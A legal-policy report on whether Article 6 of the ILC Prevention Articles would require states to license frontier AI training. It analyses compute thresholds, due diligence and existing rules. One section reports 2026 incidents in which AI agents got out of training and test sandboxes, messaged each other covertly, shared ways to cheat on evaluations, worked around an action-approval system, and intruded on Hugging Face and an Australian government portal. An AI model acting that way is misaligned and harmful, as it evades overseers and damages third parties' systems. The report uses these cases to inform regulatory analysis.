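# Prior authorization under Article 6 of the ILC Prevention Articles and the licensing of frontier AI training

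## What is Article 6, and when would it reach AI training?

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 1947 to write down existing rules of international law and propose new ones. Its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (the Prevention Articles) are nineteen articles on lawful but dangerous activities that a state allows on its own soil and that could cause damage in another country. They place the main duties on the "state of origin", the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out the activity.

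Article 6 obliges the state of origin to require its permission before a hazardous activity begins. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies train them for months in very large data centers. If that training counts as a hazardous activity as the International Law Commission defines the term, a company would need the state's permission to start it.

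### Where the articles came from, and their legal standing

The Commission took up the subject in 1978 because its earlier work on state responsibility dealt only with wrongful acts, and a state could do serious damage abroad even if it broke no rule and took due care. Pemmaraju (2023), the special rapporteur who guided the text to completion, recounts what followed in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted rules that would regulate dangerous activities without banning them. By 1994, the drafts required prior authorization.

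During the drafting, after the gas leak at Bhopal, at an Indian plant that the American company Union Carbide controlled, developing countries objected to answering for risks that only a foreign parent company understood. A 1989 draft would have bound a state only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, which did not satisfy the objectors either. Under the final commentary, a state answers for what it knew or should have known. A government that hosts an AI developer faces a similar problem, because the developer will nearly always know more about the model than the government does.

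The Commission wrote the 2001 text as a framework convention and recommended that the General Assembly adopt it. The Assembly "took note" of it, meaning that it received the text without endorsing it. No treaty had followed by July 2015, the date of the UN's index page for the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. A resolution by the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, still referred to the "Draft Articles". No state has therefore bound itself to Article 6 by ratifying it.

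The underlying duty to prevent significant transboundary harm is more firmly established. It already binds states under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. A circulated text of the United Nations (2026) resolution on climate change treats the duty as customary and, for greenhouse gases, as one that states owe to the international community as a whole. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, voted against it, but that vote was about climate policy and does not show that the country rejects the customary rule.

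It is less clear whether custom also requires prior permission. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) calls this requirement a "fundamental principle" and cites two cases. In Trail Smelter, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for ensuring that a smelter stopped sending fumes into the state of Washington. In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. Neither tribunal based its decision on a missing permit, and the Commission claims only that its rule is "compatible with" Trail Smelter.

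The more recent Pulp Mills case (2010) gives some idea of the consequences a breach of procedure might have. As Pemmaraju relates, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached a treaty with Argentina by authorizing mills on a shared river without first informing it. The Court found no breach of Uruguay's substantive duties and treated its own declaration of the procedural breach as a sufficient remedy.

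Article 6 is probably best read as describing what a careful state does. The customary duty is due diligence, which requires a state to make an effort to prevent harm but not to guarantee that harm will never occur. A state that let a covered activity run without ever requiring its approval would have trouble showing that it had made that effort.

### The rule in outline

The first of Article 6's three paragraphs says that the state of origin must require its prior authorization for every activity the articles cover. This means that the operator, the person or company carrying out the activity, must get permission from a governmental authority before starting. For AI training, the operator is the developer.

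The same paragraph requires new authorization for a "major change" in a covered activity, which the Commission explains as a change that may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. It also requires authorization for any plan to change an activity outside the articles in a way that may bring it within their scope.

The second paragraph extends the requirement to activities already under way when the state adopts it, and obliges the state to review any authorizations it has already issued for them. Under the third paragraph, if the operator breaches the terms of the authorization, the state must take appropriate action, including ending the authorization where necessary.

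Other articles set out the procedure for deciding on a permit. The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad (Article 7). If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it and wait up to six months for their response before deciding (Article 8). Those countries can insist on consultations, but they have no veto.

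### Which activities the articles cover

Article 1 sets the scope, and the Commission's commentary breaks it into four criteria:

- International law does not prohibit the activity.
- Somebody plans it or carries it out in the territory of a state, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control.
- It involves a risk of causing significant transboundary harm.
- The harm would come through the activity's physical consequences.

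"Significant" is a fairly low bar. The harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Risk combines probability with magnitude, so the articles cover both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster. Most of the worry about frontier AI is about a low chance of disaster.

The physical consequences criterion is contested. The Commission requires harm to result from the physical quality of the activity, not from an intervening policy decision, but harm from an AI model may pass through software and somebody's choice to use it. Foreseeable risk is also contested, because the Commission counts only dangers that a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen at the time, and AI researchers disagree about how great the danger is. Everything that follows assumes that frontier training meets all four criteria.

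The articles never mention AI, but that alone doesn't exclude it. The Commission considered annexing a list of hazardous activities and decided against it, partly because "fast evolving technology" would soon make any list outdated. It also left states free to name covered activities in their own legislation or in agreements with each other. A government could avoid the argument over physical consequences by naming frontier training in a statute and licensing it on that basis.

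An activity that was safe when it began can later come within the articles. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, after which continuing to operate it is an activity involving risk. New scientific knowledge can also bring an activity within the articles by revealing a weakness that was always there. Training methods that seemed harmless when a developer adopted them could therefore come within the articles even if the developer changes nothing.

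### A different route to a duty to regulate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. Its argument does not rely on the Prevention Articles.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. States developed the principle for the environment, but Druzin and colleagues argue that it now also covers public health and dangerous technologies, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology.

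The right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects in its own, separate Article 6, gives precaution a legal basis. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interprets this right as requiring states to act with due diligence on reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats that never materialize. In a complaint against Australia, the Committee considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human Rights has been more specific about dangerous activities, and expects a state's rules to govern "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity".

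The first step is the weaker one. As Druzin and colleagues report, a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general or customary principle, and the International Court of Justice declined in Pulp Mills to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. The right to life is a stronger basis, but the Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental threats, so the extension to AI is Druzin and colleagues' own inference.

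Druzin and colleagues also respond to the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulating AI for existential risk would give up sure benefits to avoid speculative harms. They reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes that nobody can assign a probability to.

The human rights argument does not depend on physical consequences, and tribunals already hear human rights complaints. But the European Convention on Human Rights binds neither the United States nor China, and Druzin and colleagues expressly leave open what form regulation should take. Article 6 has no tribunal of its own, but it specifies an instrument, the permit, and has rules on when an operator needs a new one.

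### How a developer makes a frontier model

A permit must specify what it covers, and developers build a frontier model in stages. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is one continuous process of computing those weights from data or feedback.

Pre-training is the first run and usually the largest. The software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), measures the error, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this across trillions of tokens of general data. During the run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment. Each checkpoint is a usable model that people can test, copy or steal well before the run ends.

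Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behavior more likely. Much of the behavior users associate with the product, such as following instructions, refusing some requests, and working through long tasks with software tools, comes from this stage.

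Next, the developer's staff often use the model internally for code, experiments and testing before any outsider has access. During this period it may run on the company's own network. The developer then releases the model, either by offering it as a service and keeping the weights on its own servers, or by publishing the weights, after which nobody can reliably recall them.

The stages overlap in practice. Developers use unfinished models internally, keep training models they have already released, and build new models from old weights. The choice of which stage should trigger the duty to get permission is a legal one, and the engineering does not determine it.

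The size of a training run is easier to pin down. Engineers measure it as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run uses, and for pre-training they commonly estimate it with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N counts only the "active" parameters that a given token uses.

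Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which will serve as the standing example:

C = 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the developer has 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 87 days, roughly half the time Article 8 gives neighboring states to respond.

The formula is an approximation. It omits some of the compute used to process long texts, as well as the trial runs that come before the main one. Post-training has to be counted separately, particularly reinforcement learning, where the model uses compute to generate the attempts it then learns from. The estimate is still convenient for a licensing authority because the developer chooses N and D before the run begins, so the developer and the authority can both know C before anyone can test what the model will be able to do. That helps explain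 why some lawmakers have tied legal duties to a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the duties apply.

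## What does it mean for a state to require authorization?

A compute threshold can identify the training runs that need permission, but it doesn't define permission. Under Article 6(1)(a), the state of origin must "require its prior authorization" for any covered activity "carried out in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control". The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) defines authorization as "granting permission by governmental authorities to conduct an activity covered by these articles". The commentary's next sentence lets states choose the form of authorization.

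Territory usually determines which state must act. The Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, and if two states claim authority over the same activity, the one where it takes place prevails. If an American company trained a model in a Norwegian data center, it would need Norway's permission. If the run used data centers in two countries at once, each country would have to comply, jointly with the other where appropriate.

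### Finding out, deciding and regulating

The International Law Commission reads Article 6(1)(a) as obliging a state to "ascertain whether activities with a possible risk" of significant harm abroad are taking place, because a state cannot require permission for activities it does not know about. The word "possible" extends this duty to activities that may turn out to be harmless. The commentary to Article 3, which sets out the general duty of prevention, describes the duty to identify risky activities as continuing, so a single survey would not be enough.

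The International Law Commission's earlier draft, *International Liability for Injurious Consequences of Acts Not Prohibited by International Law* (1994), gives more detail on how hard a state must look. For activities already under way, the Commission warned that a state may not wait for other states or private parties to bring it the information, but must make reasonable efforts in good faith to find it. The Commission did not expect governments to examine everything, and suggested clues such as an activity's energy source, the substances it uses and its location.

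Frontier training leaves clues of this kind. The example used in this report, a run on 20,000 chips, needs a specialized building, a large electricity supply and equipment that few companies make. A government that first learned of such a run when the company launched the product would struggle to show that it had looked for them.

The state must also decide whether to grant permission, through its "governmental authorities". In the 1994 commentary, the Commission expected operators to carry out most of the preceding risk assessments themselves. It also allowed the state to name a non-governmental body to evaluate them, as long as the government accepted responsibility for the conclusions. It made no such allowance for the permission itself, so a private auditor could examine a developer's training plan and recommend a license, but a public authority would have to grant it.

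A state that refuses authorization must enforce the refusal. The International Law Commission's position in 1994 was that if a state refused permission for an activity already under way and then failed to stop it, the activity would be assumed to be continuing with the state's knowledge and consent.

Finally, the Commission expects the state to take "a responsible and active role in regulating such activities". The state's work therefore continues after it grants the permit, and Article 5 gives some idea of what this involves.

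### What Article 5 adds

Article 5 requires states to take the legislative, administrative or other action needed to implement the articles, "including the establishment of suitable monitoring mechanisms". The International Law Commission explains that states need not get involved in operational matters. Where a private company carries out the activity, the state must establish and apply a suitable regulatory framework. An AI regulator would not have to choose the training data or run the data center.

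The Commission wants states to go beyond passing a law and take "specific measures to ensure the effectiveness" of the articles. The monitoring it has in mind is the kind of inspection that states generally carry out for hazardous activities. It also mentions quasi-judicial procedures and a chance for the people concerned to make representations. The operator pays for prevention to the extent that it is responsible for the operation, while the state pays for administration and monitoring.

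The Commission adds that a state may set up its monitoring before it approves the activity. With AI training it would probably have to, because a government that began hiring inspectors on the day it granted the license might not have them in place before the 87-day run in the standing example ended.

### Which forms count

The Commission did not list acceptable forms of authorization, so any form has to be tested against the four requirements that emerge from the text. A governmental authority must give permission, it must do so before the activity starts, it must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad (Article 7), and it must have been able to refuse.

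An individual license meets all four. The developer submits its plan for a particular run, and the authority examines the plan and grants or refuses permission.

A general license gives permission in advance to everyone in a class who meets published conditions. A government might, for example, allow any training run below a certain amount of compute if the developer protects the weights to a stated standard. The definition of authorization does not require a separate document for each operator. But Article 7 calls for an assessment of the harm "that activity" could cause, and the International Law Commission declined to draw up a list of hazardous activities partly because risk depends on "the specific context and the manner of operation". An assessment of a whole class is informative only if its members are much alike. That may be true of small, routine runs, but frontier runs are few,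 and developers design each one to produce something new. The state would also have to require users of a general license to identify themselves, or it would not know who was relying on it.

Tacit consent is harder to judge. Suppose a developer submits its plan and may begin training if the authority does not object within 60 days. The authority has the essential power to refuse. If officials study the plan and deliberately let the deadline pass, the state has made a decision. If nobody reads the plan, the developer still gains a legal right to train, even though the state has made no decision based on an assessment.

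The 60-day deadline also conflicts with the six months that Article 8 gives notified countries to respond, because permission could take effect while they were still reading the documents. A state could avoid both problems by treating its own silence as refusal. It could also avoid them by starting the clock only after it had reviewed the assessment and received the replies, but developers would then gain little from the deadline.

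A registration system is a licensing system if training without an entry in the register is illegal and the registrar can refuse an entry because of the risk. If every applicant is registered automatically, the state learns who is training models but does not authorize the training.

Notification alone is not enough, for the same reason. A developer that tells the government about a training run 30 days ahead helps the government meet its duty to find out, but the government has not given permission. A power to halt the run later would not fix this, because authorization must come before the run starts. If the government could forbid the run during those 30 days, notification would become a form of tacit consent, with the same difficulty of interpreting the government's silence.

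### Why the state must be able to refuse

A legislature would not satisfy Article 6 by creating a "training permit" that officials must issue to every developer who completes the application. The International Law Commission lets states choose the form of "such authorization", but whatever they choose must still amount to permission from a governmental authority, and an official who cannot withhold permission is only acknowledging receipt of the application.

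The rest of the procedure also presupposes that the state can refuse. There would be little point in basing the decision on an assessment, or in waiting for other countries' views, if approval were certain. The Commission discusses what should happen when a state denies authorization, and Article 6(3) provides for ending an authorization already granted. Other countries have no veto, so if the state of origin gives up its power to refuse, no one else can refuse in its place.

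Under a law that entitles developers to a permit once they meet certain safety conditions, officials can still refuse a developer who fails to meet them. Such a law should count as requiring authorization if the conditions address harm abroad and somebody checks before the training run that the developer has met them.

A government also could not excuse itself by saying that its own law gives it no power to refuse authorization. Britain tried a similar defense in the Alabama arbitration, which concerned Confederate warships built in British shipyards during the American Civil War. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that the British case seemed to overlook a neutral state's obligation "to amend its laws when they were insufficient". The Commission cites this passage to explain due diligence under the Prevention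 Articles.

### How the rule changed between 1994 and 2001

Four successive versions of the rule used identical wording to define authorization and to let states choose its form. They differed in what the state had to achieve and what others could assume it knew.

| Year | Number | What the state owes | What the commentary expects it to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Article 11 | It "shall ensure" that nobody carries out covered activities without its prior authorization | It must "be aware" of them, and the Commission presumes that it knows |
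| 1996 | Article 9 | Same wording | It must "ascertain" whether they are taking place, and the presumption remains |
| 1998 | Article 7 | Its prior authorization "is required" | It must "ascertain", without the presumption |
| 2001 | Article 6 | It "shall require its prior authorization" | Same as in 1998 |

Taken literally, "shall ensure" makes the state responsible for the outcome. If a developer trained a model in secret, the state would be in breach however hard it had tried to detect the training. Under the 2001 wording, the state must have a requirement in place, and under Article 5 it must apply that requirement. A secret run would then put the state in breach only if the state had been careless. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) already described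 the general duty of prevention as a duty of conduct, not of result.

The presumption of knowledge put the burden of proof on the state of origin. Without it, a state that fears harm must show that the state of origin knew or should have known of the activity. The duty to ascertain makes this easier to show, because a state of origin that never checked for such activities can hardly use its ignorance as a defense.

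The International Law Commission added duties of supervision as it removed the presumption. The 1996 article on implementation did not mention monitoring. In 1998 the Commission added "suitable monitoring mechanisms" to that article, called prior authorization a "fundamental principle" for the first time, and expressly required the state to act against operators who broke the terms of their authorization. The later versions are therefore more lenient toward a state that a developer has deceived, but they require more of its administration.

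### Does customary law require permission, or only care?

Because the Prevention Articles are not a treaty, a state's binding obligation is the customary duty of due diligence. The International Law Commission describes this as the care "expected of a good Government", one that has a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. The required care increases with the hazard and with the state's wealth. It also changes over time, so a state must keep up with technology.

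"Ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but would cause grave harm if they did, call for "a much higher standard of care". If frontier training carries a small chance of disaster, it belongs in this category. Most of the countries that host it are rich and could not claim that they lack the means to meet this standard.

The Commission's modern example of a failure of due diligence is the pollution of the Rhine in 1986 by chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz. Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately, but that admission does not show whether adequate regulation would have included a permit.

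Trail Smelter, one of the two decisions that the International Law Commission cites under Article 6, is mostly about results. As the Commission recounted in 1996, the tribunal set a permanent regime under which the smelter could continue operating, and provided for compensation if fumes caused damage even while the smelter followed the rules. A Canadian permit would not have been a defense. The regime resembles a set of license conditions, except that an international tribunal wrote it after the damage had occurred.

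The other, Corfu Channel, arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The judgment requires a state to act when it knows of a danger, but does not require a system of permits. The Commission connected this duty to authorization in its 1994 and 1996 commentaries, where it argued that a state which must authorize an activity can be presumed to know about it.

*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* comes closer to licensing, because Uruguay did require permission for its mills. It broke its treaty with Argentina by granting that permission before informing the commission the two countries had set up for the river, according to the International Court of Justice's case page.

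The judgment's account of due diligence applies beyond that treaty. Jutta Brunnée, a professor of international law, quotes it in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). Due diligence requires suitable rules, some vigilance in enforcing them, and "the exercise of administrative control applicable to public and private operators". It also requires a state to assess the potential effects of an activity that may cause significant harm. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, reads the judgment as recognizing environmental impact assessment as a duty under international law. Licensing is an obvious way to exercise administrative control, but the Court did not say it was the only way.

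The 2015 judgment in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua contributes less on this point, because the governments themselves had carried out the disputed works and there was no private operator to license. The Court found that Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its environmental impact. Brunnée objects that the Court, in this judgment and in Pulp Mills, seemed to treat a missing procedural step as a breach of the prevention rule only if harm followed. On that view, a state could skip every precaution before a training run and breach the rule only if the model later caused damage.

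The International Court of Justice closed that gap in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (July 23, 2025). According to Brunnée in Völkerrechtsblog, the Court held that a failure to take appropriate action can be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". The Court also accepted that precaution is part of due diligence, and that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This matters for AI because the indications of risk are disputed and the worst harm has not happened.

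The opinion describes what a careful state must have in place in more detail than the earlier cases. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* lists the elements of this standard, starting with a national system that includes legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. States must also "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess risks, which is close to the duty to find out under Article 6. The Court says that granting licenses for fossil fuel exploration may be an internationally wrongful act. In a separate declaration, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland want states to take the burning of fossil fuels into account when they license production. Both passages concern how a state uses its power to license, not whether custom requires a licensing system.

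The opinion's support is limited because it is advisory and deals with the environment. The Court also called for "stringent" due diligence because the scientific evidence on climate change is so strong, and a state hosting AI developers could reasonably argue that no comparable body of evidence exists for AI.

None of these decisions makes a permit an essential part of due diligence, so a state could argue that it does not need one. Such a state might pass a law that sets security standards for frontier training, requires developers to report every run and submit an assessment in advance, gives inspectors access, and lets a regulator forbid a run before it starts. The state would then have rules, administrative control and a prior assessment. The International Law Commission describes the means of prevention as "legislative, administrative or other action". On this argument, Article 6 would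 be one good method among several, and a state that has not bound itself to the article could choose another.

This is probably right as a reading of customary law. But the duty to assess an activity beforehand would achieve little if nobody could act on the result, so the state would at least need the power to stop a dangerous run before it began. The remaining dispute is over what happens when the regulator has neither approved nor objected. Under the law just described, the run goes ahead, whereas under Article 6 it must wait for approval.

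Whether frontier runs can proceed by default matters most when the regulator is short of staff or knows much less than the developer, as may well be the case with an AI regulator. Because a higher standard of care applies to ultrahazardous activities, a state that let runs proceed by default would need officials able to review every run before it started. If it had such officials, requiring their consent would add little to the burden on developers.

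## Must permission come before training, or only before release?

Article 6 requires permission before an activity starts, but a state could require it before training, testing, internal use or release. Most existing rules on frontier AI focus on release.

The Prevention Articles require permission for the activity that creates the risk, so when permission is needed depends on when the risk arises. If a training run can hurt people abroad, or produces something that no later permit could control, the state has to decide before the run begins. If the model endangers nobody until outsiders use it, the state can wait, but release would then need permission under Article 6(1)(c) as a change that may turn a harmless activity into one the Articles cover.

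If frontier training is itself a covered activity, Article 6 formally requires permission before training. It is still unclear how much of the training needs permission, and whether a state would lose anything by waiting until the model exists. That depends on why training might be dangerous. Someone might steal the weights, or the model might do damage while it is still learning.

### Stolen weights

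A release permit controls what the developer does with a model, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking a checkpoint in the middle of a training run. If the model in the standing example has 500 billion parameters in total, stored at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a portable hard drive, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

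The thief may also get a more dangerous model than the public would, because an early checkpoint has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Other protections, such as prompt filters and bans on abusive accounts, run on the developer's servers and don't apply to a stolen copy.

Keeping intruders out of a research network is difficult even for a leading company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's own AI agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July. OpenAI responded in part by tightening access to model weights.

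The risk of theft alone does not make a training license necessary, because a legislature could instead order everyone who holds valuable weights to guard them. But someone would have to check the security before there were weights to steal. If training could not start until the developer passed that check, the state would already be requiring permission for training.

### Agents that reached outside systems during training

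During pre-training, a model only predicts text. When developers use reinforcement learning to train it as an agent, which carries out long tasks using software tools, it runs code and sends requests to other computers while it learns. They therefore confine it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with restricted network access. In 2026 these restrictions failed several times.

In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning for several research models that it did not intend to release. In many training tasks, the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. According to OpenAI, they gained both by misusing an internal server that supplied software packages. One agent left a note for others there on May 12, and another reached the open internet on May 26. By July 4 the agents' activity had put the server out of service. An OpenAI team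 had noticed some of this in late May, but the people leading the July response did not know that agents had used the server as a message board.

OpenAI announced better sandbox security and monitoring on August 18. On September 20, an agent training on a search task got past the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report, in which the company admits that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The run should also have stopped automatically, but staff had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

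Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the same agent as undergoing tests. But OpenAI's report refers to "the affected training run", so the incident happened during training.

The agent asked the chatbot roughly twenty questions, which was not significant harm. But Article 6 depends on risk, and the incident shows how reinforcement learning can expose outsiders to it. OpenAI said that its reward signal already penalized this behavior. However, the model has to try something before it can be penalized, so if the attempt reaches somebody else's computer, the damage is done before the model learns from the penalty.

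An incident in Australia would be a better example for a lawyer if it were clear whether the agent was still in training or already released. In June, a government website for Medicare statistics denied an OpenAI agent's request for information. The agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. The files held aggregate statistics, and officials did not believe the agent had seen any personal medical information. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and notified Australia on September 10.

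BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls the agent's work both a "training exercise" and an "evaluation". If it was training, an American company's training run intruded on a foreign government's system before any release, which is close to the situation the Prevention Articles describe. We can infer little about the training run from the incident if it was an evaluation.

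### Agents that reached outside systems during testing

The most serious incident of the year happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well models could find and exploit flaws in software. Agents broke out of their sandboxes and intruded on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13.

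OpenAI had given these agents fewer safeguards than its released products have, to find out what the models could do. A model can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders during a test than after its release.

Other tests also reached third parties. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) describes how agents spent about two months leaving each other advice on a largely dormant programming wiki. They made more than 15,000 edits, many about how to cheat on the tasks OpenAI was using to assess them. On July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model it was testing had acted on real accounts and services outside the test. The Institute contained the activity within roughly an hour, according to OpenAI.

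Internal use also carries risks. OpenAI suspended its staff's use of a new model after incidents in which the model worked around the system that approved its actions.

None of these cases strictly supports a license for the training run. Testing and internal use both involve a model that already exists, so a state could allow training without a license and require permission for dangerous tests and for internal use.

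### How far training caused the July intrusion

OpenAI's explanation of the July intrusion makes this separation less tidy. The company identified four patterns of behavior behind it:

- cheating to get a better score
- persisting with tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without authorization
- adopting goals from other agents

Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced it. Severe forms of unauthorized communication also increased during a run. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the behavior emerged in its research environment more than two months before the intrusion.

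Other causes came from the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. The agents that did most of the damage also used an extremely large amount of computation to reason about each task.

The International Law Commission accepts that there may be "several intermediate links" between an activity and the harm it causes. A state therefore could not dismiss training as a cause merely because a test came between the training and the harm. But the July intrusion would have been easiest to prevent at the testing stage. A training license would have helped if its conditions had also covered testing, or if it had required OpenAI to tell a regulator in May what its agents were doing.

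The evidence about the training stage is also thinner. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its report draws on six days that two of its staff and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which began on July 7, after the May and June events. Public information about those earlier runs comes mainly from the company.

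David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside groups have to weigh how hard they can press a company that controls their access. A licensing authority with a legal right of access would not have that problem.

### Why a state might wait for release

The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 1 gives some support to the argument for waiting until release. The Commission calls the risk of an activity "primarily a function of the particular application", along with its context and how someone operates it. A set of weights on a disconnected server hurts nobody. Most of the disasters people fear from AI require someone to use the model, or at least run it.

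A legal commentary on Mondaq describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as essentially Mythos 5 with certain guardrails added. Anthropic offered Fable to the public but restricted Mythos to selected organizations because it considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. If the two share most of their training, a regulator ruling on the original run would have had little basis for telling them apart, because the difference in risk came from the safeguards and the choice of users.

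Requiring permission only before release would also burden developers less. Most of the six months that Article 8 gives other countries to reply could then overlap with the 87-day run and the testing that follows it. If training needed a license, the run could not start until the replies had arrived or the six months had passed. The requirement would also cover many experimental models that never leave the company.

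These are good reasons for a separate decision at release, but they don't show that the first decision can wait until then. The Commission made its remark about application to explain why it had not drawn up a list of hazardous activities, not to say when permission is due. It also made an exception for certain ultrahazardous activities, such as nuclear power and spaceflight. A nuclear plant needs permission because of what could happen inside it, regardless of how people use the electricity. Frontier training, if it is ultrahazardous, belongs with these exceptions.

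How an operator carries out an activity also matters during training. A run in a secure sandbox is less dangerous than the same run in an insecure one, and a regulator could check the sandbox before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

Safeguards at release may also be weak. Within days of Fable 5's launch, reports appeared that users could override its guardrails. The gap between the two models was then smaller than Anthropic had intended.

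The model that drove the July intrusion is a harder case for release-only licensing. OpenAI built it for internal research and did not intend to release it, so the company would never have had to apply for a release permit, and no regulator would have examined the model.

The evidence from 2026 supports prior permission most strongly for reinforcement learning, because agents got onto the internet during that stage of training. A state that relied on these incidents alone could leave pre-training unlicensed and require permission before the model first began to act. The case for licensing pre-training depends mostly on the risk that someone will steal the model's weights. A state concerned about theft cannot wait until reinforcement learning to require permission, because by then the developer already has weights worth stealing.

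### What the existing rules require

Any existing rule can be compared with Article 6 by asking whether the rule applies before the activity starts, whether it lets officials refuse permission, and whether it covers training.

| Rule | What triggers it | Is it prior? | Is it permission? | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Partly. Notice may fall due before the run ends | No | Partly. The developer gives notice, but the power to restrict a model concerns the market |
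| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes for publication, which must come no later than release | No | No, though large developers report on risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same compute and revenue figures as California | Yes for registration, which opens before the law takes effect | No | It covers developers, without approving individual runs |
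| China's filing rules | Public AI services able to influence opinion or mobilize people | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Advanced cyber capabilities | Yes, before release | No, review is voluntary | No |
| Commerce Department letters to Anthropic (US) | Exports of, or foreign access to, the models named | Not for Fable 5, which was already public | Yes | Only if they restrict foreign staff who develop models |
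| White House accord (US) | A company's signature | No | No | Not as a condition of training |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of knowing that it will. The run in the standing example would pass that figure on its fifteenth day, but the developer knows the planned total from the start, so the duty to notify can arise before training begins.

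A developer may have to notify the European Commission about a model, but it does not need the Commission's consent to start training. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, fine them, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. These powers may deter a developer from starting a reckless run. The EU AI Act is difficult to apply to a model that stays inside an American company, because it is built around models that companies place on the European market.

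The Act gives the authorities information about incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. According to Nolan, serious incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. A regulator can use what it learns from a failure in one training run to judge the next only if it has a say in whether the next run goes ahead.

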